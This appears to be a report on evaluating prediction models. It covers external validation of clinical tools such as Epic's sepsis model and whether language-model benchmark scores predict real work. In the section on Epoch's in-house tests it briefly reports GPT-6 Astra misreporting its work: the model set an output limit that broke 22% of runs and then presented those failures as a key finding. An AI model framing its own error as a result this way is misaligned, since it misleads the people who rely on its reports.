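independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A simulation with the same error rates but independent errors predicted about 94%.

People disagree on many of the sentence pairs, so some shared "errors" may reflect doubtful labels. But adjusting for the disagreement on each item explained at most about a third of the shortfall. Weighting the judges with the Dawid–Skene method or by their accuracy closed no more than 11% of it, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers. By the formula, adding a tenth judge with the same average correlation would raise the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 2.21. Having an expert grade a random 200 of the items would help far more, because those grades would show how often the whole panel is wrong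 together.

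## Testing a model outside the data it was built on

A hospital considering a sepsis model first sees the developer's figures, which usually come from other hospitals and earlier years. Even if the labels are perfect, these figures may not hold for the hospital's own patients. Medical researchers call testing a model on cases from a different period, place or population "external validation". *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* argues that machine-learning research has understudied this problem, and much of the established procedure comes from medical statistics.

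### Designing the test

An external test has seven steps:

1. Name the population, the moment of prediction and the use. "Adults in our emergency department, scored every 15 minutes so that a nurse can check those flagged" is specific enough to test.
2. Choose the kind of test.
3. Freeze the model and its threshold before looking at any results.
4. Define the labels in the same way as the evaluation you want to compare with.
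5. Calculate how many cases the test needs.
6. Report discrimination, calibration and the results at the working threshold.
7. If the results differ from the developer's, find out why.

A model's target population and intended use determine which data are suitable for testing it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the example of UK Biobank, a research database restricted to people aged 40 to 69, which can't be used to test whether a model works for anyone younger or older. The inputs must also be available when the prediction is made, so a test of a model meant for use before surgery can't use anything recorded during the operation as an input.

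| Kind of test | Cases | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | Patients admitted to the same hospital after the training data end | Changes over time | Whether the model works elsewhere |
| Other site | Patients at a similar hospital | Dependence on one hospital's equipment and habits | Whether it works at a third hospital |
| Other population | For example, a community hospital's patients, for a model from a teaching hospital | Whether it works for people unlike those it learned from | Which difference caused a failure |
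| Silent live trial | Current patients where the hospital will use the model, with the output hidden from staff | Whether it copes with live data, including late and missing entries | Whether alerts help patients |

Freezing a model means applying it exactly as its developer specified. If a hospital retrains the model on its own records, the evaluator should freeze the retrained version and test it on patients who arrived after those records end. Fixing the threshold in advance matters just as much, because an evaluator who picks one after seeing the results can reach any true positive rate and will learn little about how a threshold chosen beforehand would have performed.

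A common rule for the sample size comes from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, who recommend at least 100 positive cases and ideally 200 or more. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found calculations based on simulation more reliable than such rules. For results at a threshold, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, provide formulas. For the true positive rate, the number of patients needed is

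N = TPR × (1 − TPR) / (SE² × p),

where p is the base rate and SE the largest acceptable standard error. They suggest a 95% confidence interval no more than ten percentage points wide, which means a standard error of about 2.55 points. If the true positive rate is 80%, the test needs about 246 septic patients. That takes 2,460 patients at a base rate of 10%, but 12,300 at a base rate of 2%.

### What to report

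Discrimination is how well the scores separate positive from negative cases, and AUROC is its usual measure. Assessing calibration requires a plot of predicted against observed risk, along with two numbers. The observed/expected ratio is the number of positive cases divided by the number the model predicted. The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are spread correctly, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

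Riley and colleagues show why an evaluator needs both the observed/expected ratio and the calibration slope. They tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The ratio was 1.01, which is almost perfect, but the slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated risks above about 20%. This might not matter much in practice, because doctors are more likely to base a decision on whether the risk is above 5% or 10%, and the model was well calibrated in that range.

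A model can also have a good AUROC but perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's opioid risk score in three health systems and found an AUROC of 0.815 but very low sensitivity. An evaluator should therefore report the two-by-two table at the threshold the hospital will use, and the number of alerts per day.

Riley and colleagues prefer to judge a threshold by its net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false alarms from the benefit of correct ones:

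net benefit = (TP − w × FP) / N.

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of one correct alarm. If a hospital would accept up to nine needless checks to find one septic patient, w is 1/9. The example model, with 80 true and 90 false positives, then has a net benefit of 80 − 90/9 = 70 per 1,000 patients, while checking everyone would give 100 − 900/9 = 0. On the ward with a base rate of 2%, the model's net benefit is only 16 − 98/9, or about 5 per 1,000, but by this measure it is still worth using there.

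### Four kinds of distribution shift

When a model does worse at a new site, the cause is usually one or more of four differences between the old data and the new.

| What differs | Sepsis example | How it usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The new hospital's patients are older | Inputs have a different distribution, which is visible without labels; AUROC may rise or fall |
| Base rate | 2% of patients have sepsis instead of 10% | Positive predictive value drops and predicted risks are too high, but the true and false positive rates hold |
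| Link between input and outcome | Better early care means that the same vital signs lead to sepsis less often | Predictions are wrong for patients with the same inputs as before, which only labels can reveal |
| Recording | A laboratory reports lactate in different units | One input has gaps, sudden jumps or impossible values |

A change in inputs can lower AUROC even if every predicted risk is right. This happens when the new patients' risks are closer together, which also lowered the Epic model's AUROC in intensive care. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 heart disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 on the developers' data to 0.64 on new data. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the median was 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more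 alike.

If only the base rate changes, the same correction fixes every prediction. The evaluator converts the predicted risk to odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For example, a model built at a hospital with a base rate of 10% might predict a risk of 30%, which is equivalent to odds of 0.43. For a hospital with a base rate of 2%, the evaluator multiplies these odds by 0.18, which gives odds of 0.08 and a risk of about 7%. If predictions for some patients are still wrong after this correction, something else has changed too.

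Van Calster and colleagues also cite EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. One study tested it on operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The patients had become older, which raised their predicted risk, while improvements in care had probably weakened the link between those risk factors and death. AUROC showed no steady decline, so an evaluator who reported only AUROC would have missed the problem.

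Differences in how data are recorded can be hard to notice because a model may depend on them without anyone intending it. A model that detected hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, weight and other personal traits, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A hospital with one scanner could not expect an AUROC close to 0.78. A model trained on careless blood pressure readings may even do worse with careful ones.

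To diagnose a gap, it makes sense to check first how the data were recorded, because comparing units and missing values takes little effort and a recording error can look like any other kind of shift. The evaluator can then compare the inputs and the base rate, and finally check calibration among patients with similar inputs.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

A new hospital has its patients' records long before it has trusted labels for them, so it may want to estimate the model's accuracy from the records alone. This is impossible without further assumptions. If x stands for a patient's recorded inputs, then

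accuracy = sum over all x of P(x) × P(output is correct, given x).

The records show how common each input x is and what the model outputs for it, but not how often patients with that input are septic, which the second term depends on.

Suppose the example model flags 11.4% of patients at a new hospital. If its true positive rate is still 80% and its false positive rate still 10%, the evaluator can calculate the base rate:

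p = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.114 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 2%.

But the model would also flag 11.4% if the base rate were still 10% and its true positive rate had dropped to 24%, so the hospital couldn't tell the two cases apart from the number of alerts. The full distribution of scores isn't enough to distinguish them either, because the scores of septic patients may have changed too.

Another approach is to assume that accuracy within each kind of patient stays the same. If a model is 95% accurate for patients under 65 and 80% accurate for older ones, its overall accuracy is 89% at a hospital where 60% of patients are under 65, and should be 84.5% at one where only 30% are. The estimate is wrong if older patients at the new hospital have illnesses that their records omit, and the method can't estimate accuracy for kinds of patients absent from the old data. Unlabelled records can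 reveal a shift, but measuring its effect on accuracy requires labels from the new site.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers had adequately tested it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, scored it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.63, against Epic's reported 0.76 to 0.83. These are the results at a threshold of 6:

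| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of the septic patients, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It raised an alert for 18% of all stays, so flagging the same number of stays at random would have identified about 18% of the septic patients. Only 183 of the septic patients it flagged had not already received timely antibiotics.

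Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so the whole gap in AUROC can't be attributed to the change of hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed the model with billing codes as labels and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. Evaluating the model on the Michigan patients with Epic's labels as well would have shown how much of the gap came from the hospital and how much from the definition.

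In later tests, the model still performed well below Epic's figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. Three of these covered the sepsis model and provided 11 results from different hospitals or studies. The average AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the highest base rates, about 12%, had the two lowest AUROCs, which may be another effect of risk compression.

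The confidence interval describes the average. To estimate what another hospital should expect, an evaluator needs a prediction interval, which accounts for how much hospitals differ. The spread of the 11 results gives a rough 95% prediction interval of 0.50 to 0.80, which ranges from useless to fairly good. This interval may still be too narrow, since nine of the results came from one hospital network and the other two from Michigan.

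A threshold may not carry over either. In the two Michigan studies, the AUROC was 0.63 and 0.62, but at the same threshold of 6, the positive predictive value was 12% in the study with a base rate of 6.6% and 8% in the one with a base rate of 4.9%. By the formula, the difference in base rates alone would reduce the predictive value from 12% to 9%.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes Epic's response that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients.

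### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using Sepsis-3 as the label. At each health system, they looked for the threshold that caught 60% of septic patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
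|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Teaching hospital | Teaching hospital | Six academic and community hospitals | Safety-net hospital |
| Septic encounters excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Base rate after these exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
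| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Michigan's positive predictive value follows from the other numbers in its column:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.13.

With MetroHealth's base rate of 1.8%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 0.06. MetroHealth's was 0.20, because its false positive rate was 4% instead of Michigan's 17%. A hospital therefore can't predict its own results by combining its base rate with another hospital's error rates. The model did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict.

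The researchers excluded patients who became septic before a usable score existed, because Epic advises against relying on first-hour scores when no complete blood count is available. Excluding them makes the model look more sensitive than it would be in use. If these patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity drops from 60% to about 42%, and MetroHealth's to 48%. Many of them may have been obviously ill on arrival, so an alert would have added little. But the lower figures are better estimates of the share of all sepsis cases the model would catch at a hospital.

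Version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. This is good evidence of improvement because both versions were tested on the same encounters and labels. However, version 1 had not scored above 0.72 in any of the results that Patel and colleagues collected, which suggests that this test was easier than previous ones. Some of version 2's high scores therefore probably come from the choice of hospitals, labels and exclusions.

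Each health system had retrained version 2 on its own past patients before the test, so the researchers were testing four models built by the same method. They had no results for the model without retraining. The study supports the claim that Epic's method, applied to a large health system's records, produces a useful ranking of patients. It doesn't show how well the model would perform as delivered, and a small hospital may not be able to retrain it, since Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. Retraining also partly explains the wide range of thresholds, because a score of 30 may not mean the same thing in two retrained models. The researchers chose each threshold from the test data to give a sensitivity of 60%.

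Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the unmodified model in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using scores that version 2 had produced silently during 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. At a score of 25, the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model caught 62% of septic patients with a positive predictive value of 14.5%. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the retrained versions. Retraining may still help, but nobody has yet shown by how much. That would require comparing both versions on the same patients.

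Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC a second way and got 0.62. For the figure of 0.86, they compared each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset with each other patient's highest score during the whole stay. For the figure of 0.62, they checked, for each hour of the stay, whether patients with high scores became septic in the next eight hours. Measured this way, only 4% of alerts were correct. When they simulated muting repeat alerts for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53.

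Wong and colleagues also calculated results for individual predictions, and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. The Boston figure is probably lower because it averages separate AUROCs for each hour after admission. Most sepsis there began in the first 12 hours, and comparing patients only at the same hour gives a model no credit for scoring everyone higher early on. The AUROCs for version 2 therefore range from 0.62 to 0.92, and some of that range comes from how they were calculated, not from the hospital. The results for individual predictions are the most relevant to a nurse who has to respond to each alert. If the model only puts patients on a watch list once per stay, the results per patient are more relevant.

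### How often models lose accuracy elsewhere

AUROC usually falls when a model is tested outside the data it was built on, but version 1's fell unusually far. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) covers 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Researchers had tested only 84 of these models at a hospital that had not supplied training data. AUROC was 0.037 lower there on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, and the changes ranged from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140.

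The evidence covers fewer hospitals than the number of studies suggests, because 83% of the externally tested models used one or both of two public American datasets. Rockenschaub and colleagues also couldn't separate a loss of accuracy from a change in patients. A rise in AUROC at a new hospital most likely means its patients were easier to rank.

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, is among those that performed well on outside data. Duke trained it on patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio, where its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. A 2024 preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives Duke's own AUROC as 0.882 on patients from the original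 period and 0.943 on later ones, though its discussion puts the original figure at 0.83. Compared with any of these Duke figures, the model's AUROC in Ohio fell little or not at all.

The results at a threshold varied more between departments. When the researchers set each department's threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct, the model caught 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department and 27% at a standalone one, even though the standalone department had the highest AUROC of the four. Sepsis was probably rarer there, which makes a given share of correct alerts harder to reach. When they set the thresholds to catch 60% of cases, 24% and 16% of alerts were correct, respectively, a much smaller difference.

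Sepsis Watch had some advantages over the first Epic model. The researchers used Duke's definition of sepsis in Ohio, so the label stayed the same at the new hospital. They also tested it only on patients who came through an emergency department, where Epic's version 2 also seems to do best. Its success shows that a model can work far from where it was built, several years later and during a pandemic. This result is weaker evidence that Sepsis Watch would do better than Epic's model in the same hospital, since no one in these studies compared them on the same patients.

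### One external test or repeated local tests

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may wrongly take the word "validated" as approval for clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval for a new setting of 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice the predicted number.

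They conclude that researchers should test promising models in many more places and keep monitoring them. They object to journals requiring one external test with every new model, because developers can choose a setting that gives a favourable result.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues go further and propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, then on current patients without using its predictions in their care, and repeat the test for as long as the model is in use. Many models rely on inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as when staff order tests. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between those cities. On this view, a model that works in one hospital but not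 in another isn't necessarily defective, and each hospital should judge it only by its results there.

The Epic results support the case for local tests. A hospital that relied on Michigan's figures for version 2 would have expected far more false alarms than Emory or MetroHealth had, and one that relied on MetroHealth's would have expected too few. But hospitals would lose useful evidence if local tests replaced external ones altogether. A hospital deciding which model to buy needs evidence before it has access to any of them, and good results at many different hospitals are a reason to expect good results at the next one. The 2021 Michigan study gave hundreds of hospitals a warning about a model that few of them had examined. If each had tested it privately, many might never have learned that the problem was widespread.

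Small hospitals also have too few cases to test often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the true positive rate from 80% to 70%, an evaluator needs about 290 septic patients from before the change and 290 from after it. A hospital with 10,000 encounters a year and a base rate of 1.8% would take about 19 months to collect each group. It would have to pool its results with similar hospitals or accept that it can detect only large changes. It can check the model's inputs and the number of alerts every day without labels. It can then run a new labelled test when these change or when it replaces a laboratory machine, adopts a new treatment or installs a new version of the model. Once staff act on the alerts, treatment changes the outcomes, which is a problem even for a large labelled test. The silent trial before launch may therefore be the hospital's best chance to measure the model's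 accuracy.

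## Whether benchmark scores of general-purpose models carry over to real use

An external test of a sepsis model starts with a named population and use, but a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT has neither. The same model drafts contracts, repairs software and answers questions about a rash, for specialists and for teenagers. Nobody can draw a random sample from all those uses, so benchmark authors write questions meant to represent an ability, such as mathematical reasoning. Readers then assume that a model with the ability will be useful at work. Getting from a benchmark score to that conclusion requires two inferences, from the questions to the ability and from the ability to what people achieve with the model.

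### Construct validity

A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct. Psychologists developed the idea for personality tests, which have no reference standard comparable to a biopsy. They use several kinds of evidence to assess it.

| Kind of evidence | What it requires | Example for a test of legal reasoning |
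|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The questions cover all the important parts of the ability | Contracts and procedure, as well as criminal law |
| Predictive validity | Scores predict later performance in real settings | High scorers write memos that lawyers accept |
| Convergent validity | Scores correlate with other tests of the same ability | Models rank similarly on a bar exam |
| Discriminant validity | Scores correlate less with tests of other abilities | Scores don't simply follow those on a test of general knowledge |

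Discriminant validity is hard to establish for tests of language models. Stronger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so a correlation between two reasoning tests is weak evidence that either one measures reasoning.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark authors handle these questions. They searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 2,189 mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model cut these to 522. After reading those, 29 experts kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A reviewer filled in a standard questionnaire on the ability each paper tested and on its tasks, scoring and claims.

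| Finding | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Authors did not define the ability | 21.8% |
| Authors gave a definition that others contest | about 37% (47.8% of those with a definition) |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Only artificial tasks, made up for the test | 28.5% |
| Exact matching for at least some of the scoring | 81.3% |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test when comparing models | 84.0% |
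| No evidence of construct validity | 46.6% |

The review also found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their questions from whatever data were at hand and another 27.0% took some of them that way, although its recommendations give 27.0% as the total. Questions chosen for convenience can be easier than those that come up in real use, in ways nobody intended. For example, people sit the American mathematics competition AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large, awkward numbers.

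These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded only 46 of the papers, and their average kappa was 0.52. The review also counts every benchmark equally, however many people rely on it, and leaves out those that AI companies released without peer review. A benchmark can be valid even when its justification is missing. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics, even though it was published without an analysis of models' errors. Their main reservation was about using GSM8K scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

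### Sources of a gap

Even a benchmark with good construct validity can poorly predict how a model performs in real use. Besides wrong answer keys, this has five common causes, and each requires a different test.

| Reason | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model saw the test questions, or close copies, in training | Write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores |
| The test tasks are cleaner than real ones | Use complete tasks from somebody's job, with the files, tools and loose ends that come with them |
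| The test counts one attempt, but the user needs the model to be right every time | Repeat each question, vary its details and count only consistent success |
| Automatic grading ignores part of what makes work good | Ask the people who would receive the work whether they would accept it |
| People use the model badly | Randomly assign people to work with or without it |

To test whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training, an evaluator has to allow for differences in difficulty between old and new questions. Suppose a model scores 90% on a published test and 78% on newly written questions. An older model, which finished training before the test came out, scores 80% and 76%. The older model can't have seen either set, so its drop of four points suggests the new questions are slightly harder. The other eight points of the newer model's 12-point drop probably come from having seen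 the published questions. This assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally, which is more plausible if their abilities are similar.

A benchmark can also lose validity without any leak. If developers keep the training methods that raise a popular score and discard the rest, they gradually fit their models to that test. A different kind of task might reveal this, but new questions in the same format won't, because the model has become good at the format.

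### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that solve very hard problems are reliable on easy ones. Its 544 questions need no expertise and come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran 18 models on the questions repeatedly.

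The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When one success in several tries was enough, they reached 100%. But when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest count ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Two models can both score 97% on an ordinary benchmark but differ in how quickly their reliability falls over repeated tries, which depends on whether their errors are random. If a model is right with probability p on each try and its errors are independent, it gets k tries in a row right with probability p<sup>k</sup>. At 97%, it would process 20 invoices without a mistake only 54% of the time. If a model instead fails on the same 3% of invoices every time, repetition does no further harm, and the user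 can learn which ones to check.

In the exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Someone who uses a model only for text may therefore see fewer of these errors.

The researchers kept a question for the exam only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes failures much more common in the exam than in ordinary use, so the 85.8% does not estimate reliability on easy questions in general. Choosing questions based on those five models' mistakes may also slightly favour newer models over them.

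### Code that passes its tests

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether a software project's maintainers would accept code that passes a benchmark's tests. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), its researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but none of the solutions the researchers reviewed was ready to use. Common problems included missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code. The researchers estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that passed.

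METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so the researchers also had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score.

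Without the human solutions for comparison, ordinary strictness and inconsistency among reviewers would have counted against the agents. The comparison still puts the agents at a disadvantage in one respect, because a human programmer can revise a solution after a reviewer objects and the agents had only one attempt. The gap is likely to be smaller for an employer who plans to have someone review the model's code and return it for revision. The agents are also now at least a year old. Newer models may write cleaner code, so an evaluator would need to repeat the review before applying the 24-point gap to them.

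### Medical advice to the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes an experiment led by Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford, who also led the review of benchmarks. In the experiment, 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any method they would normally use, such as a search engine.

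| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

On both measures, people with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The conversations help to explain why, as users often left out important details and often did not choose a correct condition that the chatbot had mentioned among others. Neither problem arises in a medical exam, where the question contains all the relevant facts and the model's answer is final.

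The researchers also had another language model play the patient, as a cheap substitute for recruiting people. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results poorly predicted where real people would fail. Evaluators therefore need to test real people to find out how the public will fare.

The study's participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully than someone reading about it. The three models date from 2024, and a newer one may prompt users for details they leave out. A higher exam score would not be evidence of that improvement, because the models in the study already named the right condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. It would take another trial with people, which should report the difference in results between those with the model and those without it.

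### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also tests models on the work of its own staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one unaided attempt at each task. Graders compared the work with the requirements for a human employee and counted how many it met.

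Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. They still consider this a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

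*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, gives results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to use them as graders.

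A gap of 17 points is large, but the number of tasks is small. If there are 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference is 25 / √11 = 7.5 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0 to 34 points, so Fable 5.2 is probably better at this work, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

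Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score then describes the work models can't yet do well, so it doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that a model could take over.

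The Remote Labor Index applies a stricter standard to a wider range of work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare the model's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the model succeeds only if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best rate was 2.5% when the index first came out.

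Much of the difference between 82% and 15.8% may come from the scoring. Epoch gives credit for each requirement, whereas a client accepts or rejects the whole project. A model with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of ten requirements meets all ten only 14% of the time. A buyer comparing such figures first needs to know whether they include partial credit.

### Whether rankings hold

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this evidence. They reply that people mainly use benchmarks to find out which of two models is better, and that a test can do this even if its scores are far from real performance.

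The best historical evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, researchers had been using the same test images for years, and many suspected that models had become good at those images in particular. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The earlier progress was real, since each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones.

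Most of the drop may have come from how the new images were chosen rather than from the models. Recht and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of the old images by checking how often people agreed that a photograph showed the object in its label. With only a few people per photograph, these agreement rates were noisy, and the new images ended up slightly harder than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* and found that only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

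The computer scientist Moritz Hardt bases a general defence of benchmarks on such results. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, not the scores. Harder questions lower every model's score in a similar way, so they mostly leave the ranking unchanged, as the wrong answer keys in FrontierMath did.

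Nearly all the ImageNet models learned from the same photographs and did the same task, so they were about equally prepared for the test. Companies now train general-purpose models on different, mostly secret data, so one model may have had far more training on a given type of question than another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings from different benchmarks then became much more similar. This supports the view that a stable order exists, but that order reflects how well models can perform after the same extra training, while customers buy them as released.

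The comparisons from 2026 give a mixed answer.

| Models | General benchmark | Work or reliability test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | FrontierMath v2, Tier 4: 88% and 72.5% | Remote Labor Index: 15.8% and 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | Epoch index in October: 166 and 169 | Epoch's tasks: 65% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Epoch index: nearly tied | Epoch's tasks: 82% and 65%; GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx and Humanity's First Exam |

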